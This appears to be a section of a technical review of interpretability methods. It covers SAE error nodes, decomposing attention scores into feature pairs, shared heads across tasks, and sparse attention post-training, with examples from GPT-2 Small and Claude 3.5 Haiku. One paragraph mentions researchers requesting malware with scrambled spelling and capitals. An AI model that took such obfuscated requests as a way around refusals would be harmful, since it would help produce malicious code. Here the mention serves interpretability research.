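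In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active on text inside square brackets. An earlier feature for opening brackets raises its activation and one for closing brackets lowers it, mostly through attention head 1.1, which attends to brackets regardless of the current token. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the activation at "3", and other features, mainly the one for closing brackets, subtract the excess. If this account is right, the feature should be stronger inside nested brackets and should fade with distance from the opening bracket, because the head's attention to that bracket weakens. Ge and colleagues observed both effects.

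### Information outside the dictionary

Most feature circuits are less complete, partly because of SAE error. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the vector that later layers read. On the task prompts, they left 6% of its variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

An error's share of the variance doesn't measure its importance, though. In the earlier worked example, the error was (0, 0.35), only about 16% of the activation's squared length. Its share of the effect on a later component could range from none, if the component reads only the first coordinate, to all, if it reads only the second. Marks and colleagues therefore treated each error as a node in the circuit and scored it by its effect on the answer.

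Error nodes can make a circuit seem to explain more than it does. Suppose a circuit reproduces a logit difference of 4, of which 2.4 comes from features and 1.6 from error nodes. Its faithfulness is 1, but even perfect labels for all its features would explain only 60% of the behaviour. A researcher can trace even less back to the prompt, because the features receive some of their input from earlier errors. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or about 51%, leads back to the prompt through features.

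A feature-level account sometimes leaves most of a model's processing unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent what the transcoder's features fail to capture, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. They point out that such text is unlike the transcoder's training data. The transcoder may therefore be least useful on the unusual inputs that researchers most need to explain.

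Errors also complicate ablation. Li and Subramani computed each error on the intact run and held it fixed while they zeroed features. When they ablated a feature in an early layer, the later layers still received the original errors, including any information those errors contained about the right answer. This could make features look less necessary than they are, and may partly explain why ablating the recurring features didn't reduce accuracy on the name task. But the errors alone can't have preserved the answer, because ablating each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name with the same errors in place.

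Two tasks can share an error node, as they can share an attention head, without using the same information in it. If the circuits for numerals and months both include the error node at layer 10, the tasks may share information that the dictionary missed, or the two errors may have nothing in common. A count of shared nodes should exclude error nodes, with their contribution to the effect reported separately.

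### Why a head attends where it does

Most of the methods so far also hold attention patterns fixed, which for some behaviours leaves out the most important step. When the prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found that the attribution graph for this prompt has a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it selected it.

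A head selects by computing a score for each pair of positions, which a softmax then converts into attention weights. Leaving out a constant factor, the score that position i gives to position j is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

An SAE writes each of the two vectors as a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which is a sum of features, plus an error ε. Leaving out the SAE's bias, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_p \sum_q c_p^i\, c_q^j \,\bigl(f_p^{\top} W_{QK} f_q\bigr)}_{\text{pairs of features}} + \underbrace{\hat{x}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j + \varepsilon_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j}_{\text{error terms}}$$

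Here $c_p^i$ is the activation of feature p at position i. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt.

Suppose that the prompt also mentions an Uncle Bob and that an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt". The table shows what each feature at the two names adds to the score.

| Feature at the name | Weight when paired with "Aunt" | Sally | Bob |
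|---|---|---|---|
| "follows Aunt" | 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | inactive |
| "first name" | 0.5 | 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Error terms | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the head's attention is split between only these two names, Sally gets 95%. Without the "follows Aunt" feature, each name would get 50%. The "first name" feature adds 1.0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the split between them, though it increases their attention relative to the other words in the prompt. A list of the largest terms in Sally's score alone would therefore give the wrong impression of why the head attends more to Sally than to the other name.

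Ge and colleagues use this expansion in the second of two steps. They first hold attention fixed and replace every MLP block with a transcoder, so that each active feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones. They call the result a linear computation graph. Its contributions are exact for the replacement model on that prompt, so the method doesn't need the linear approximations used in attribution patching. The researchers remove all the SAE errors, which they can't interpret, and prune the features with low scores. Pruning a feature also removes any credit that earlier features received through it. For example, a feature that contributes 2 through a node that stays in the graph and 1 through a pruned node scores 2, not 3. They then expand the attention scores that matter into feature pairs and trace those features back in turn.

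In one example, a sentence mentions "WebM" twice, and at the second "Web", GPT-2 Small predicts "M", mostly through induction head 5.1. The copied content comes from features for the letter M at the first mention. The head attends to the first "M" mainly because a "Web" feature at the current token pairs with features at that "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". An earlier head, 2.2, supplies most of the input to these previous-token features.

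This explains much more than a fixed pattern does, but it may not predict what the head does elsewhere. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 attends strongly only when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. The WebM sentence meets that condition, since "in" comes before "Web" both times. But the pairs Ge and colleagues report would also fit a head that needs only one match. Smaller terms or the errors may account for the difference, but we can't tell from a single prompt how many matches the head needs.

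In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the same expansion to a larger model. They also measured how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. This is difficult when the features are several layers apart, because at each layer in between, information can pass through any one of the heads or none. With 12 heads per layer and three layers, there are 13³ = 2,197 routes. They therefore used an SAE at every layer of the residual stream, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

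In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name respond to any name and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers reduced the feature for such names at "Sally", only in the relevant heads' calculation of attention scores, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally". The feature therefore affects where the heads attend and is also part of what they could copy. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

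The expansion still has two main limits. First, it gives the attention scores, but the attention weights depend on how those scores compare across positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the terms that suppress the other positions. Second, the number of terms grows quickly, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for one score in one head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the size of the problem by looking for a few low-dimensional subspaces in which a match between the two positions produces a high score.

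SAE error can also keep researchers from tracing a computation further after they have explained the attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature, and supported this by moving the feature from one option to another. But they could not determine how the model computes that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from other tokens.

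### The same features in different algorithms

Even without errors, labels can be misleading, because the text on which a feature is most active may fit several descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it was a feature for adding the digits 6 and 9. Both labels fit the examples, but the first describes the result of the calculation rather than its inputs. They corrected the mistake by checking the feature on every two-digit sum, but such a complete check isn't possible for features that concern refusal or grammar.

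A list of active features also leaves out features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to include a "can't answer" feature whose activation is zero. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

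The active features can also vary while the output stays the same. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. You therefore couldn't tell from the graph for one prompt which features produce "during" on another.

The same features can fit more than one algorithm, as a yes-or-no question shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that compare the two words directly. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and "discordance" heads do so when they don't. Their outputs lead to features for plausible or discordant statements, and then to the answer. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, and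 features for bananas, yellow and correct answers would all fit that account too.

The features at "banana" that feed into this step are similar on both prompts, and their differences don't explain the change in answer. The prompts differ in which heads carry the information. To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input used to compute the heads' attention scores. The discordance heads then carried the information instead of the concordance heads, and the answer changed to "No".

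The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attended more to the second number, and when it was whether 18 + 6 = 23, the discordance heads did. The attention scores came from features for 5 or 6 paired with features for numbers separated by an interval of 5. The colour and arithmetic tasks may therefore share an operation that checks whether two things fit, even though it acts on different features in each. Comparing only the input features would miss this. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic than for colour, because the researchers describe attention patterns and feature pairs for arithmetic but no intervention. They call their overall conclusion preliminary.

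Two prompts can also use the same heads but different features. Ge and colleagues compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that begins "When Mary and John". GPT-2 Small answers "Mary" to both and uses the same heads. When Mary comes second, the heads use a feature for whatever follows "and". When she comes first, they use a feature for the likely main topic of a text. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' evidence that "and" is an important cue in the name task. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it concerns only two sentences, but it shows that heads and features have to be studied together.

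One attempt to get full explanations from feature circuits failed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David reports a project that applied a version of Marks and colleagues' method to single predictions by GPT-2 Small. This version scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss and used no corrupted prompt. The table compares the model's top prediction with the tokens that the highest-scoring feature promoted.

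| Prompt | Top prediction | Promoted by the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | various surnames for a Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | code |

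David counts the first and fourth features as matches, but even for these, the connections from earlier features explained nothing. Each had three main inputs, two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. Two of the three inputs were the same for both predictions, so they can't explain why the model chose a parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

The lack of a corrupted prompt may be part of the reason, since nothing removed the features that would matter equally on a similar prompt. The test also covers only five prompts and the strongest few connections, so it is weak evidence against feature circuits in general. It does show that the last feature can have a sensible label even when the path leading to it is hard to understand.

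The SAE features for the greater-than task are narrow and hard to combine into one algorithm. David blames this on SAEs approximating one layer at a time, and suggests cross-layer transcoders as the solution, citing the account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that work also used a different model, far more features and extensive manual grouping, so it's unclear which difference mattered. When Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, the greater-than features were still narrow and hard to combine.

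Interventions on a graph can also leave the algorithm uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, checked the direction of the result, and chose the layer at which the change had the most effect. A successful test of this kind supports the broad outline of a graph but gives little evidence about the strength of individual connections, which would distinguish one algorithm from another with the same features.

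### Training the model to be sparser

Instead of improving the tools, researchers can change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave existing models additional training that penalises attention between tokens. For every pair of positions, the model learns whether to open a gate. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target τ:

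$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the set of open gates in layer ℓ. The penalty strengthens when the loss is below the target and relaxes when it is above. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention connections, which is less than one per token in an average head. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%.

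The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that preserved 90% of the logit difference on several tasks, including the name and greater-than tasks. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. To copy a string of letters, sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 in the original. The reduction in connections partly follows from the training objective, since a connection with zero weight can't be in a circuit. The smaller reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler.

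Sparsity also helps with attribution graphs. In GPT-2, explaining 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined what these heads attended to. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues suppressed were at the other end of the attention connection, at the position where the model was about to answer. Both models use such features to direct attention, but perhaps in different ways.

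Draye and colleagues used the penalty to train a small model to add two-digit numbers, and its attention patterns come close to a readable algorithm. The first layer attends to the two digits to be added, and the next attends to the carry only when there is one. A model trained without the penalty solved the same problems, but its attention was spread over most of the tokens.

The method's loss targets were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. At these targets, the typical probability of the right token is about 2% lower for GPT-2 and 4% lower for OLMo. The training sequences were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so it is uncertain how well such sparse attention works on long texts. Cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute, so all the results on attribution graphs come from GPT-2.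 The MLP blocks remain as dense as before, and the transcoders that replace them don't reproduce their outputs exactly.

The circuits also describe the sparse, retrained model, not the original. Draye and colleagues added a training term that keeps the two models' predictions similar, but similar predictions don't require the same internal steps. If two tasks share a head in the sparse model, a researcher would have to test that head in the original too, because retraining may have caused one of the tasks to start using it.
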